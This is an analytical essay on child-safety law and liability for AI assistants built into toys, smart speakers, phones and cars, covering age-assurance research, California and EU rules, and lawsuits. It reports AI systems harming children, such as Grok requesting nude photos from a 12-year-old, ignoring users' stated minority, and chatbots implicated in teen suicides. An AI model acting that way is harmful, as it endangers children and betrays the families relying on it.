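Suppose a carmaker sells cars in California with an assistant that counts as a companion chatbot because it chats freely and remembers its users. Adam's Law applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available, which could include both the carmaker and its model supplier. The carmaker has several options, but each has drawbacks.

The account in the car may show that the driver is an adult, but a nine-year-old in the back seat also uses the assistant. To determine each user's age, the carmaker would have to tell the two apart or make the assistant respond only to the driver.

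A company that keeps children out avoids most of the law's duties, but it must still determine users' ages and publish how it does so. If it can't get a user's age from an operating system or app store, it must meet the standard in California's social media law. Eichen and Leong report that under the proposed rules for that law, neither an age limit in the terms of service nor a user's own statement of their age would be enough.

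**The carmaker could treat everyone as a child.** It then wouldn't need to know who is speaking, but the assistant would forget the driver's earlier conversations, end a chat after an hour and stop chatting after two hours in a day. The company may relax these settings only once it actually knows that a user isn't a child. The carmaker could keep directions and climate control in a separate command system so that a driver doesn't lose them on a long trip.

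Under this third option, the company would also have to:

1. assess the risks before it adds the assistant, and again before any update that materially changes how it works
2. build in spoken reminders that the assistant is AI, and a way to reach a crisis line, perhaps through a connected phone
3. block sexual and romantic conversation for every user
4. offer parental controls, and test by January 2028 whether children and parents can find and use them
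5. publish a child safety policy and give outsiders a way to report incidents

Tesla could not keep Grok's Romantic mode under this option, because the exception for known adults covers only the default settings. The company would have to determine users' ages instead.

The carmaker could also restrict the assistant to driving tasks, so that it no longer meets the definition. Many carmakers may prefer this, since few people buy a car to talk with its assistant. This would be good for children, but adults would lose a feature that some of them like and that GM and Google have only just started to offer.

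Carmakers also have to consider laws outside California. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. The requirement therefore applies whether or not an assistant counts as a companion.

### Europe's ban on exploiting a child's age

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI in any product. Since February 2, 2025, companies may not sell or use an AI system in the EU that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age and materially distorts their behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies even if the company didn't intend this effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

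The ban could apply to a speaker, phone or car as well as to a toy, but it is hard to break by accident. A frightening answer about Hitler wouldn't break it, because the answer doesn't distort a child's behavior. An assistant that pleads with a lonely child every night not to leave comes much closer to breaking it if the child loses sleep or withdraws from friends. Farah Nasser reported that Grok asked her son for nude photos, which could have led to serious harm if he had complied. But a regulator would also have to show that Grok exploited his age, which is difficult if the software had no indication that he was 12.

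The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a lower threshold. It covers everyone's personal data, so the visiting classmate has rights over a recording even without a profile. But those rights may be hard to use because the account holder controls the speaker's history.

The parental consent rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only when a company relies on consent to process personal data and offers an online service directly to a child under 16, or under a lower age set by a country, which can't be below 13. A company that sells an assistant to adults may therefore avoid this rule. If the company relies instead on its own legitimate interests, it must weigh them against the user's, and the GDPR calls for particular care when that user is a child.

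### Congress and the state laws

No federal law yet replaces California's rules, and the House and Senate remain divided over their own proposals on children and chatbots.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced another bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025 to stop companies from offering AI companions to minors. As introduced, it would also require everyone who uses an AI chatbot to have an account and verify their age. This would be especially difficult for shared devices, because a kitchen speaker that answers anyone could hardly comply without identifying every guest.

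Efforts to override state AI laws have so far either failed or made an exception for children. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them but leave child safety laws in place. The order didn't explicitly protect child safety laws from lawsuits, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

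A free speech challenge may be a greater threat to Adam's Law, because the law limits what a chatbot may say to a child. The Daily Journal reports that TechNet and other industry groups have often won cases against laws in California and elsewhere. If a court struck down the limits on conversation, the rest of the law, including the audits, could survive.

### The four devices compared

The table uses the earlier example of the nine-year-old who asks the same question of a talking bear, the kitchen speaker, a parent's phone and the family car. In this example, each device uses a language model and is in a place where the law applies.

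| Law | Talking bear | Kitchen speaker | Parent's phone | Family car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Covered: made for children | Disputed: depends on whether the company knows a child is speaking | Not covered, unless the company learns that a child is using it | Not covered, unless the company learns that a child is using it |
| UK Children's Code | Covered: made for children | Covered: the ICO names speakers for the general population | Covered, but the company sees an adult's account | Disputed: probably covered, but there is little evidence of how many children use it |
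| UK Online Safety Act | Disputed: depends on whether it searches the web | Disputed: may count as a search service | Disputed: may count as a search service | Disputed: may count as a search service |
| California SB 243 | Covered, if it acts as a companion | Disputed: depends on memory and emotional output | Disputed: probably covered if the assistant has memory | Disputed: depends on how freely it chats and what it remembers |
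| Adam's Law, mostly from July 2027 | Covered, if it acts as a companion, though California's toy ban will already prevent its sale | Disputed: same exclusion as SB 243 | Disputed: same definition, and the child may pass as the parent | Disputed: same definition, and a passenger's age is hard to determine |
| EU ban on exploiting age | Covered, but only for significant harm | Covered, but only for significant harm | Covered, but only for significant harm | Covered, but only for significant harm |
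| EU data protection law | Covered, and parental consent may be necessary | Covered, but the parental consent rule may not apply | Covered, but the parental consent rule may not apply | Covered, but the parental consent rule may not apply |

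## How can a shared device tell that a child is speaking?

Adam's Law lets a company choose between determining how old its users are and giving all of them the protections meant for children. Age assurance is any method of finding out or estimating whether a user is a child, from asking for a birth date to checking identity documents. Companies designed most of these methods for personal accounts, which usually have one user.

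A nine-year-old and a visiting classmate may both use a kitchen speaker through an account that a parent opened. Even a strict age check at setup would miss the classmate, who wasn't there. Many speakers also have no screen for entering a birth date, and few people want to state their age aloud before asking for the weather. A car has a screen, but a child in the back seat can't reach it, and the driver shouldn't fill in forms while driving.

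### Ages that somebody enters

The cheapest method is to ask users how old they are, but on a shared device even an honest answer describes only the account holder. Identity documents are harder to fake, but they too show only who opened the account. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026) also warns that users might have to send these documents to dozens of platforms, and that many adolescents don't have any.

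A supervised account is better evidence because a parent supplies the age. It works well on a child's own phone, where the child stays signed in. Nobody signs in before talking to a speaker, so Google and Amazon rely on enrolled voices instead.

### Recognizing an enrolled voice

Voice recognition software turns a recording into a list of numbers that is similar each time the same person talks. When a parent enrolls a child, the software stores one of these lists, called a voiceprint, which COPPA treats as personal information. The software then compares later requests with the voiceprint. If it is set to require a closer match, it accepts fewer strangers but rejects the right person more often. Researchers usually report the error rate at the setting where both mistakes are equally common.

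Speaker verification software trained on adults makes many more errors with young children. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, measured an error rate of about 31% for kindergartners, 24% for fourth graders and 6% for tenth graders, compared with 0.8% for adults. Training the software further on children's speech cut the error rate to about 9% for kindergartners and 6% for fourth graders, but raised it to 7% for adults. Their own system, which first estimates whether a voice is a child's or an adult's, kept the improvement for children and had an error rate of 1.9% for adults.

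These figures come from comparing children within the same grade, which is harder than telling a nine-year-old from a parent. Mixing up two young siblings does little harm, since both should get filtered answers. Failing to recognize a child at all is more serious, because the device then treats the child as a guest, and some households don't filter answers for guests.

Children's voices also change as they grow, so families may have to re-enroll a child from time to time. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (2025) addresses this problem. And a voice profile can't identify the classmate as a child, because nobody has enrolled the classmate's voice.

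### Estimating age from an unknown voice

Age estimation doesn't need enrollment, so it can cover guests. Children have shorter vocal tracts than adults and usually higher voices, and software can learn these differences from recordings of both.

The most realistic test is nearly ten years old. *Age Group Classification with Speech and Metadata Multimodality Fusion* (Katerenchuk, 2017), from research at the cable company Comcast, used 15,001 commands people had spoken to their TV boxes. The commands lasted 1.2 seconds on average, and human listeners attributed about 26% of them to children. The best system combined the sound of the voice with the words and the household's viewing habits. It missed 7% of children's commands and mistook 12% of adults' commands for children's.

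Nearly all the adults it misjudged were women. The published figures imply that it misjudged about 22% of women's commands and 2% of men's. The real error rates could be somewhat different, because Katerenchuk had no record of the speakers' ages and treated the listeners' labels as correct.

Zheng and colleagues' classifier did much better, correctly labeling 99.6% of children's recordings and 95.0% of adults'. These figures probably overstate its accuracy. The children's recordings were scripted speech from a research collection, while the adults' came from YouTube, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the two collections apart. The children's test set also included speakers up to tenth grade, and it would be surprising if almost every 15-year-old still sounded like a child. The result also depended heavily on the training data. When the researchers trained the classifier on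 equal amounts of child and adult speech, it labeled more than half of the adults as children.

A company could instead have a language model judge a speaker's age from audio. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, asked several such models whether speakers were over 13. The recordings came from 28 children aged 5 to 10 and 250 schoolchildren aged roughly 8 to 11, so every "yes" was wrong. The table shows the share of "yes" answers, excluding refusals and failed requests.

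| Recording | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5 to 10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | No comparable result | 23.8% |
| Ages 5 to 10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | No comparable result | 39.5% |
| Ages 8 to 11, classroom, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8 to 11, classroom, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

All three models did worse on the shorter classroom clips, which is a problem for smart speakers because most requests are short. Gemini's estimates of the younger children's ages rose with their true ages, but on the scripted clips they were off by 1.5 years on average. Guessing seven for every child would have been off by only 1.1 years.

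Newer models may well do better, and the researchers didn't test software designed to estimate age. They cite earlier work in which people judged children's ages from isolated syllables with an average error of about 1.8 years, so a short clip contains useful information about age.

### Teenagers, accents and noise

None of these studies gives an error rate for detecting teenagers. Stewart and colleagues tested nobody older than about 11, and Zheng and colleagues didn't report their classifier's accuracy by grade. Evidence from estimating age from faces suggests that the problem is hard. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) cites US government tests in which the best facial software was off by about 3 to 5 years for teenagers. With an error of that size, the software could mistake a 15-year-old for an 11-year-old or an adult. The review rates the reliability of age estimation in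 general as low to medium.

There is just as little evidence on accents. Stewart and colleagues used two sets of recordings, both of American English. The YouTube recordings include a wider range of accents, but Zheng and colleagues didn't break down their results by accent.

Noise affected the results less than one might expect. Stewart and colleagues added recorded classroom, coffee shop and street noise, and artificial hiss, to the younger children's clips. Gemini judged the children to be over 13 in 3.7% of its answers without added noise and in between 2.4% and 11.9% with it. With only 28 children, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers didn't test the noise of a car on a highway with the radio on.

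### Failures that a company might not notice

An age check can fail without warning. In Stewart and colleagues' first round of tests, faulty Google software scrambled the recordings before Gemini received them. Gemini still answered confidently, describing mature voices and estimating an average age of 36.8 for children whose average age was 7.4. The researchers spent months looking for the cause.

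During the study, OpenAI also replaced one of the models with a new version that refused every question about whether a child was over 13. A speaker company that had tested its age check on the old model would have had to start again.

A device still has to decide how to treat a speaker when the model doesn't answer. On the six-second classroom clips, GPT-4o wrongly classified children as over 13 in 42.5% of its usable answers. If a company treated every refusal or failed request as a child, the overall error rate would be 14.7%, compared with 80.1% if it treated them as adults. A company could therefore publish a low error rate for a model that often fails to answer.

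The error rate fell below 3% in ten of twelve audio tests when the researchers asked the model both whether the speaker was over 13 and how old the speaker was, and accepted the speaker as over 13 only if both answers agreed. But a child who keeps trying may still be classed as over 13. Across 27 attempts with different background sounds, Gemini classed 68% of the younger children as over 13 at least once, although only 6.1% of its individual answers were wrong.

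### Clues in what a child says

Many assistants pass only text to the language model, and words alone are a poor guide to age. When Stewart and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-4o transcripts of the 30-second classroom clips, each model judged the children to be over 13 about half the time. In Katerenchuk's study, software that used only the words was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Predictions based on viewing habits and the time of day were even less accurate, perhaps because parents often ask for children's shows.

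A direct statement such as "I'm seven" is much better evidence, but few children give their age when they ask for a song. A company also has to make sure the assistant acts on such a statement. When testers told Grok's app that they were underage, it continued to treat them as adults.

*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes how audio models also overlook signs of age in a child's voice and so give unsuitable answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, on 290 questions in a synthetic girl's voice, each with a video, and counted 70% of its responses as unsafe. A separate age check that switches on a filter therefore seems safer than relying on the model to detect that a child is speaking.

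### Cameras and seat sensors

Unlike a kitchen, a car may already have sensors that can help detect a child. Many cars have a weight sensor in the front passenger seat that helps control the airbag, and some have cameras or radar that can detect a child left in the back. A carmaker could use these to switch the assistant to a children's mode whenever a child is on board.

Restricting the assistant whenever a child is in the car would be simple and would cover a child who only listens, but it would also restrict a parent on every school run. To restrict only the child, the car would have to use several microphones to work out which seat a voice came from, then match it to the passenger in that seat. Seat sensors also can't reliably distinguish a tall 12-year-old from a small adult. Cameras might do better, but the car would then analyze faces as well as voices.

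### How many mistakes in 1,000 requests?

Suppose a family's speaker receives 1,000 requests, 260 from children and 740 from adults, which is the same 26% share for children as in Katerenchuk's TV data. Suppose too that the speaker's age check has the same error rates as Katerenchuk's system, missing 7% of children and misjudging 12% of adults.

- 7% of 260 is about 18, so 18 children's requests get an adult's answer.
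- 12% of 740 is about 89, so the speaker restricts 89 adults' requests.

The speaker restricts 331 requests in all, and about 27% of them come from adults. The table shows that this share rises quickly as fewer children use the device.

| Requests that come from children | Children missed | Adults restricted | Adults' share of restricted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 18 | 89 | 27% |
| 10% | 7 | 108 | 54% |
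| 5% | 3 or 4 | 114 | 71% |

In a car that rarely carries children, most of the requests that the check restricts would come from adults, mostly women, even though the software is no less accurate there. If customers complained, the company might loosen the check, which would make it miss more children.

Better software would help a lot. At the error rates Zheng and colleagues reported, the family's speaker would miss about one of the 260 requests made by a child and restrict 37 requests made by adults. But audio models like those in the six-second classroom tests would miss between 40 and 110 of those 260.

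Not every mistake matters, since a child and an adult should get the same answer about the weather.

### California's age signal

California is about to require a method that doesn't involve voices. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 as AB 1043, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it this September through AB 1856. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), it works like this:

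1. When an adult sets up a device, the company behind the operating system asks for the birth date or age of the device's primary user.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When someone downloads and opens an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
4. The developer receives the bracket and must treat it as the main evidence of the user's age, unless it has clear and convincing information that the bracket is wrong.

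Operating system companies have until July 1, 2027 to offer a way to enter an age on devices set up before 2027. The state attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

The law treats a developer that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range, even if the developer ignores it. This closes the gap that COPPA leaves for companies that avoid learning users' ages, at least where a child has their own phone and a parent entered the right age, which nobody checks.

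The law does much less on shared devices. The signal describes only the primary user, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that this is unlikely to be the child when a family shares a device. The law creates no liability when someone other than that user uses a shared device. If the nine-year-old borrows a parent's phone, Gemini's developer receives the "18 and over" bracket and has complied with this law. The signal might weaken Adam's Law if companies can rely on it to treat everyone who uses the phone as an adult.

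The law probably doesn't cover the kitchen speaker. It applies to computers, mobile devices and other "general-purpose" computing devices, a term it doesn't define. The only apps it covers are those that consumers can get separately through an app store. A speaker that comes with an assistant and can't download apps seems to meet neither condition, though the answer is less clear for a smart display with an app store.

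A car is harder to classify because, although some cars have app stores, a carmaker could argue that a car isn't a general-purpose computer and that its assistant is part of the vehicle. The law also exempts "the delivery or use of a physical product". In the April version of the bill, this exemption applied only to a proposed rule for online services. Legislators dropped that rule but kept the exemption, which now applies to the whole law. Read literally, the exemption might cover phones too, so a court would surely look for a narrower meaning.

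If Gemini runs on the driver's phone through Android Auto, the phone is covered, but the signal describes the phone's primary user, not the child in the back seat.

The law may also face a challenge in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers it unconstitutional and objects that it will block young people from lawful speech (EFF, 2026). The amended law requires developers to use the signal to comply with other laws but doesn't itself require apps to block anything, so its effect on speech depends largely on what those other laws require. Alajaji (2026), in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, still expected it to start on schedule as of November 24.

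### The privacy objection

A smart speaker can't pick out children's voices without analyzing everyone's, including those of guests who may not know about the check. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* argues that collecting biometric data (measurements of a person's body or voice) for age checks is generally not privacy-friendly because the data are so sensitive. It adds that a legal duty to check ages would encourage or even oblige companies to analyze such data.

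This objection is somewhat weaker for speakers than for websites. A website that asks for a selfie collects something it didn't have, whereas a speaker company already receives a recording of each request. But an age check uses that recording for a new purpose, and adults it mistakes for children may have to hand over more data to prove their age.

The check could run on the device and report only "child" or "adult". This seems feasible because the voice recognition networks that Zheng and colleagues used are tiny compared with language models. It would also keep recordings away from outside age-checking companies. But it protects privacy less than it appears to if the smart speaker then sends the same recording to its maker for speech recognition, as an Echo does.

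A company can also promise to delete the data promptly, as the FTC's policy on age checks requires. But it can keep that promise only if it knows where its systems store the data. Stewart and colleagues had to upload children's recordings to an outside platform to use one of the models, and didn't realize that the platform kept them by default. They found out only by inspecting the platform, and then had the recordings deleted. A toy company or carmaker could miss this too, since even researchers studying hidden failures did.

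Estimating a speaker's age doesn't require knowing who they are, but the techniques for estimating age and identifying people overlap. The classifier that Zheng and colleagues built first turns each recording into the same kind of numbers that software uses to recognize individuals. A company could discard those numbers within a second, or it could keep them and be able to recognize a guest who returns next month. Outsiders can't tell which it does without an audit.

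### Filtering first

A company could instead give everyone filtered answers unless it has good reason to think an adult is speaking. If the device filters all 1,000 requests in the example, it misses no children and doesn't need to analyze anyone's voice for age. But it also restricts all 740 requests from adults, compared with 89 under the age check.

Adults can get the full assistant back by enrolling their voices, as Google allows under its "Filter responses for guests" setting. Suppose that enrolled adults make 90% of the adults' requests and that the software fails to recognize them 1.9% of the time, as in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The speaker then restricts about 87 adult requests, 13 from enrolled adults and 74 from guests, which is almost the same number as with the age check.

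Recognizing enrolled adults by voice would probably let fewer children's requests get unfiltered answers than the age check, which missed 18 of 260. A child would get an unfiltered answer only if the software mistook the child for an enrolled adult. If that happened as often as the software mistakes one adult for another, it would affect about 5 of the 260 requests for each enrolled adult, or about 10 in a home with two parents. The real number may be lower, because a nine-year-old rarely sounds like a parent.

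These figures depend on the 90% assumption, and a household with many visitors or one that never enrolls anyone would see far more restrictions. The privacy problem also remains, because the speaker must still compare a guest's voice with the enrolled ones. But the voiceprints it stores belong to adults who chose to enroll, and it can give the visiting classmate a filtered answer without guessing the child's age.

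In a car, the voice button on the steering wheel could help distinguish the driver from a child. Whoever presses it is almost certainly the driver, so a carmaker could have the assistant give full answers after a press and filtered ones after "Hey Google". This wouldn't require analyzing anyone's voice, though a child could still speak up after the driver presses the button.

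## Which company should answer when a built-in assistant harms a child?

Pressing the button on the steering wheel suggests that the speaker is an adult, but a carmaker can use that signal only if it has a say in how the assistant answers. In a Tesla with Grok or a GM car with Gemini, another company supplies the assistant. A parent whose child hears something harmful may not know which company to complain to, and the law doesn't always settle which one is responsible.

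### The companies behind one reply

An assistant's reply in a car can depend on four kinds of company. The carmaker decides whether to offer an assistant. A platform provider supplies the software that runs the screen and apps. A model supplier provides the language model, and an assistant provider adds voices, settings and filters to it. One company often fills several of these roles. In a GM car, Google provides the platform, the assistant and the model, while GM chooses which cars can get Gemini and asks owners to opt in. In a Tesla, two companies share the roles.

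| Role | In a Tesla | What they can see | What they can change or switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker and software platform | Tesla | Data from the car, but not who said what to Grok, according to Tesla | The menu and the car's settings, and probably Grok itself, through an update |
| Assistant provider and model supplier | xAI | The conversations, which it processes | The model and its filters, and probably the whole service |
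| Account holder | A parent, or nobody in guest mode | Mostly what they overhear | Kids mode, the adult-content setting and the wake phrase |

This arrangement splits up the information that would reveal a problem. Tesla's cars have cameras and other sensors that might show a child in the back seat, but Tesla says it can't link a conversation to a car. xAI processes the words but may have no sign of who is in the car.

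It is also unclear what the two companies owe each other. Mathews (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's latest blending of business interests puts his Grok AI chatbot* that neither had disclosed financial details of their partnership. A week after Grok arrived in new Teslas in July 2025, Tesla hadn't updated its privacy policy to cover Grok, and it wasn't clear whether Grok kept listening after someone opened it.

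### Suppliers' rules on children

Model suppliers set different age rules. OpenAI doesn't permit children under 13 to use its models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee questioned how companies could then market ChatGPT-based toys to three-year-olds. xAI's terms also exclude children under 13, while Google lets younger children use its Gemini app through supervised accounts.

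Google's rule is the easiest to enforce, because a parent has to turn Gemini on. xAI can do little to enforce its rule in a Tesla, where passengers don't need an account.

A supplier has more influence over the company that builds a product than over the child who uses it. OpenAI used that influence when it suspended the toy maker FoloToy, but only after outsiders had bought and tested FoloToy's bear.

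Parents usually can't enforce a contract between two companies, but its terms could still matter in court. A toy company that builds on a model whose terms exclude children under 13 would struggle to claim it had no warning. A supplier that knowingly sells to a toy company despite its own age rule would find it hard to argue that a child's use was unforeseeable.

### What the toy cases decided

In the toy cases, regulators acted against the company that sold the toy. The US government sued Apitor over location data that another company's code had collected. France sent its notice about Cayla to Genesis, although the doll relied on Nuance for speech recognition. The families who sued over Hello Barbie named both Mattel and its software supplier, ToyTalk, but they dropped the case before a court could divide liability between them.

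Part of this reasoning applies well to a carmaker. Apitor chose the outside code, put it in its app and could have read the supplier's privacy policy. Tesla likewise chose Grok and installed it in its cars. If hiring a supplier were enough to escape responsibility, a company could avoid almost any duty by buying the risky part from someone else.

But JPush did something specific that its supplier had disclosed, whereas nobody can list everything Grok might tell a passenger. That is a reason to expect a carmaker to test an assistant thoroughly, and perhaps to excuse the carmaker for a failure that good testing would have missed.

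The Apitor case also depended on COPPA, which covered the company because its robots were for children. The government didn't have to prove that any child was hurt. A family seeking compensation from a carmaker needs a different legal basis and must usually prove an injury.

### California's rule against blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording plausibly covers every company in the supply chain. xAI developed Grok, and a carmaker that builds an assistant into its cars has at least used it.

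The law alone doesn't make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* explains that everyone in California already had to take ordinary care to avoid injuring others. A family must still prove that a company failed to do so or sold a defective product. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a company may still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else was partly at fault.

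That last argument matters most for a built-in assistant. Tesla could blame xAI for the model, xAI could blame Tesla for the settings, and both could blame a parent who left kids mode off.

### Who "operates" another company's chatbot?

California's chatbot law, SB 243, puts its duties on the "operator", meaning whoever offers a companion chatbot platform to people in California. The definition doesn't require the operator to have built the chatbot, so a carmaker that installs one probably counts.

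xAI probably counts as well, because it runs the service that answers the passenger. The case against a company like OpenAI is weaker when it only sells a model to a toymaker, since the toymaker is the one that makes the chatbot available to families. Adam's Law, which adds stricter duties from 2027, leaves the same doubt about suppliers.

If xAI and the carmaker are both operators, SB 243 doesn't divide the duties between them. Each must have a protocol for responding to a passenger who mentions suicide, but xAI may be the only one that can make Grok respond properly. The carmaker would then have to get its protocol through its contract with xAI.

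Some duties are harder to share because they apply only if the operator knows that the user is a minor. If a boy in a Tesla tells Grok that he is 12, xAI's software processes that statement, but Tesla could argue that it didn't know his age because it says conversations are anonymous to it. A carmaker could reduce its duties by arranging not to see what passengers say, much as a company can benefit under COPPA by not checking ages.

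### Europe makes both companies liable

European law gives a clearer answer. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026.

The new directive expressly treats software as a product. One of its recitals adds that developers of AI systems should count as manufacturers, according to a summary by DataGuidance. An assistant built into a car is also a component of the car, and this leads to several rules:

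- The carmaker is liable for a defective component that it installed or allowed another company to install.
- The component's maker is liable too, if the component made the car defective.
- The family can claim the full amount from either company, and the two can then settle the shares between themselves.
- Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

A component maker has a special defense against liability if the fault lies in the design of the finished product or in the instructions it received from that product's manufacturer. A model supplier might therefore escape liability if it supplied a crude comic voice at a carmaker's request, but both companies would remain liable if the supplier designed the voice itself.

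Several of the rules suit assistants that children share with adults. A court must consider the needs of a product's intended users, which helps a child with a talking bear. It must also consider any reasonably foreseeable use, and Google's warnings about children in cars show that Google has foreseen use by children. A company also can't escape liability just because a defect arrived later, in a software update under its control. That rule would cover an assistant like Grok, which reached many cars in an update.

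The directive also treats a parent's mistake differently than California does. Another person's contribution to the harm reduces a company's liability only if that person is the victim or someone the victim is responsible for. A child isn't responsible for a parent, so the child's compensation shouldn't shrink because a parent left the kids mode off, although national law might let the company recover some of the money from the parent.

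Families could still struggle to prove a defect, because many will have no recording of the conversation. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company has the evidence and doesn't hand it over. But the company may not have kept the conversation. In that case, the family can ask the court to presume a defect on the grounds that the technology makes one excessively hard to prove, but it must first show that a defect is likely.

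The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health", as well as damage to property and data. It does not compensate a child who is upset for an evening. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so a family with a 2025 car might have to argue that a newer version of the car's assistant is a separate product.

The directive would also have helped with some of the toys. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can claim from the importer. If there is no importer or authorized representative in the EU, the family can claim from the company that stores and ships the toy. Many AI toys come from small companies in China, so these provisions may matter more to parents than any rule about the model supplier.

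### Chatbots in American courts

American courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product. Strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, traditionally applies to things like cars and water heaters. Courts have usually refused to apply it to words and ideas, such as the contents of a book or video game.

The most detailed ruling on a chatbot and a child is *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months in romantic and sexual conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

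The judge let most of the claims proceed. The app counted as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to block indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge also declined to decide at that stage whether a language model's output is speech, because the companies hadn't explained why "words strung together by an LLM" should qualify.

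Under this approach, a family would have a stronger case if it sued over a car's missing age check than over a particular sentence the assistant spoke. But design and content are hard to separate. A company might have to filter certain subjects to fix the design, and it could then argue that the court was regulating content.

Google's position in the case is the closest American courts have come to the problem of built-in assistants. Google didn't run Character.AI, but Garcia argued that it was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. The judge let the claim continue, finding the allegations sufficient on both the contribution of Google's technology and the company's help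 in integrating it.

The close ties alleged between Google and Character.AI helped Garcia's case. Character.AI's founders had developed a similar model at Google, and Google later supplied the specialized computing that the app ran on. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired the founders. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had designed seats with the carmaker Saturn, and that collaboration alone wasn't enough.

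An ordinary model supplier may look more like the seat company. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* stresses Google's complex history with Character.AI, and most suppliers have no such history with their customers. Google denied creating any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, but at this early stage the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true.

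No jury tested them, because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, without disclosing terms or admitting liability (Fortune (2026)). The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The ruling is still useful to other families, but a trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts.

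### What the California cases could decide

The next important answers may come from San Francisco, where a judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI in February 2026 in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The group began with 12 suits, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 it had 33, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

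The group also includes the suit by Adam Raine's family. They argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT didn't cause his death, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had been at risk for years before using it. Even if the court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, each family will have to prove that it caused the harm.

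A related case suggests that families may do better with an ordinary negligence claim. In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed features that harmed young users. The court wouldn't extend product liability to those features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Families can therefore win without calling software a product, but they must prove that the company was careless.

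State governments are suing too. Eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California's attorney general sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

The free speech defense is also unresolved. In a federal case over a shooting at Florida State University, one victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

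OpenAI provides both the model and the app in the ChatGPT cases, so even a clear win for the families would not settle how a court should divide responsibility between a carmaker and its supplier.

### Device maker, model supplier or both?

The best argument for holding the device maker responsible is that it knows where its product will be used. Tesla knows that families drive children to school, and a toymaker knows that a child will hug the bear. The device maker also picks the supplier, decides what a user can reach from the menu, and is the company whose name the parent knows.

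Some device makers, however, can neither inspect a model properly nor pay for the harm it causes. A supplier can replace a model after a toymaker has tested it, and Apitor couldn't even pay its penalty.

A model supplier can fix a fault in every product that uses its model at once, and the largest suppliers can afford to compensate families. But a supplier may not know whether a question came from a toy bear or an office computer unless its customer tells it. If it had to assume that any user could be a child, it might restrict answers for everyone or refuse to serve children's products at all. The model is also not always the only problem, since FoloToy's bear gave inappropriate answers with models from two suppliers.

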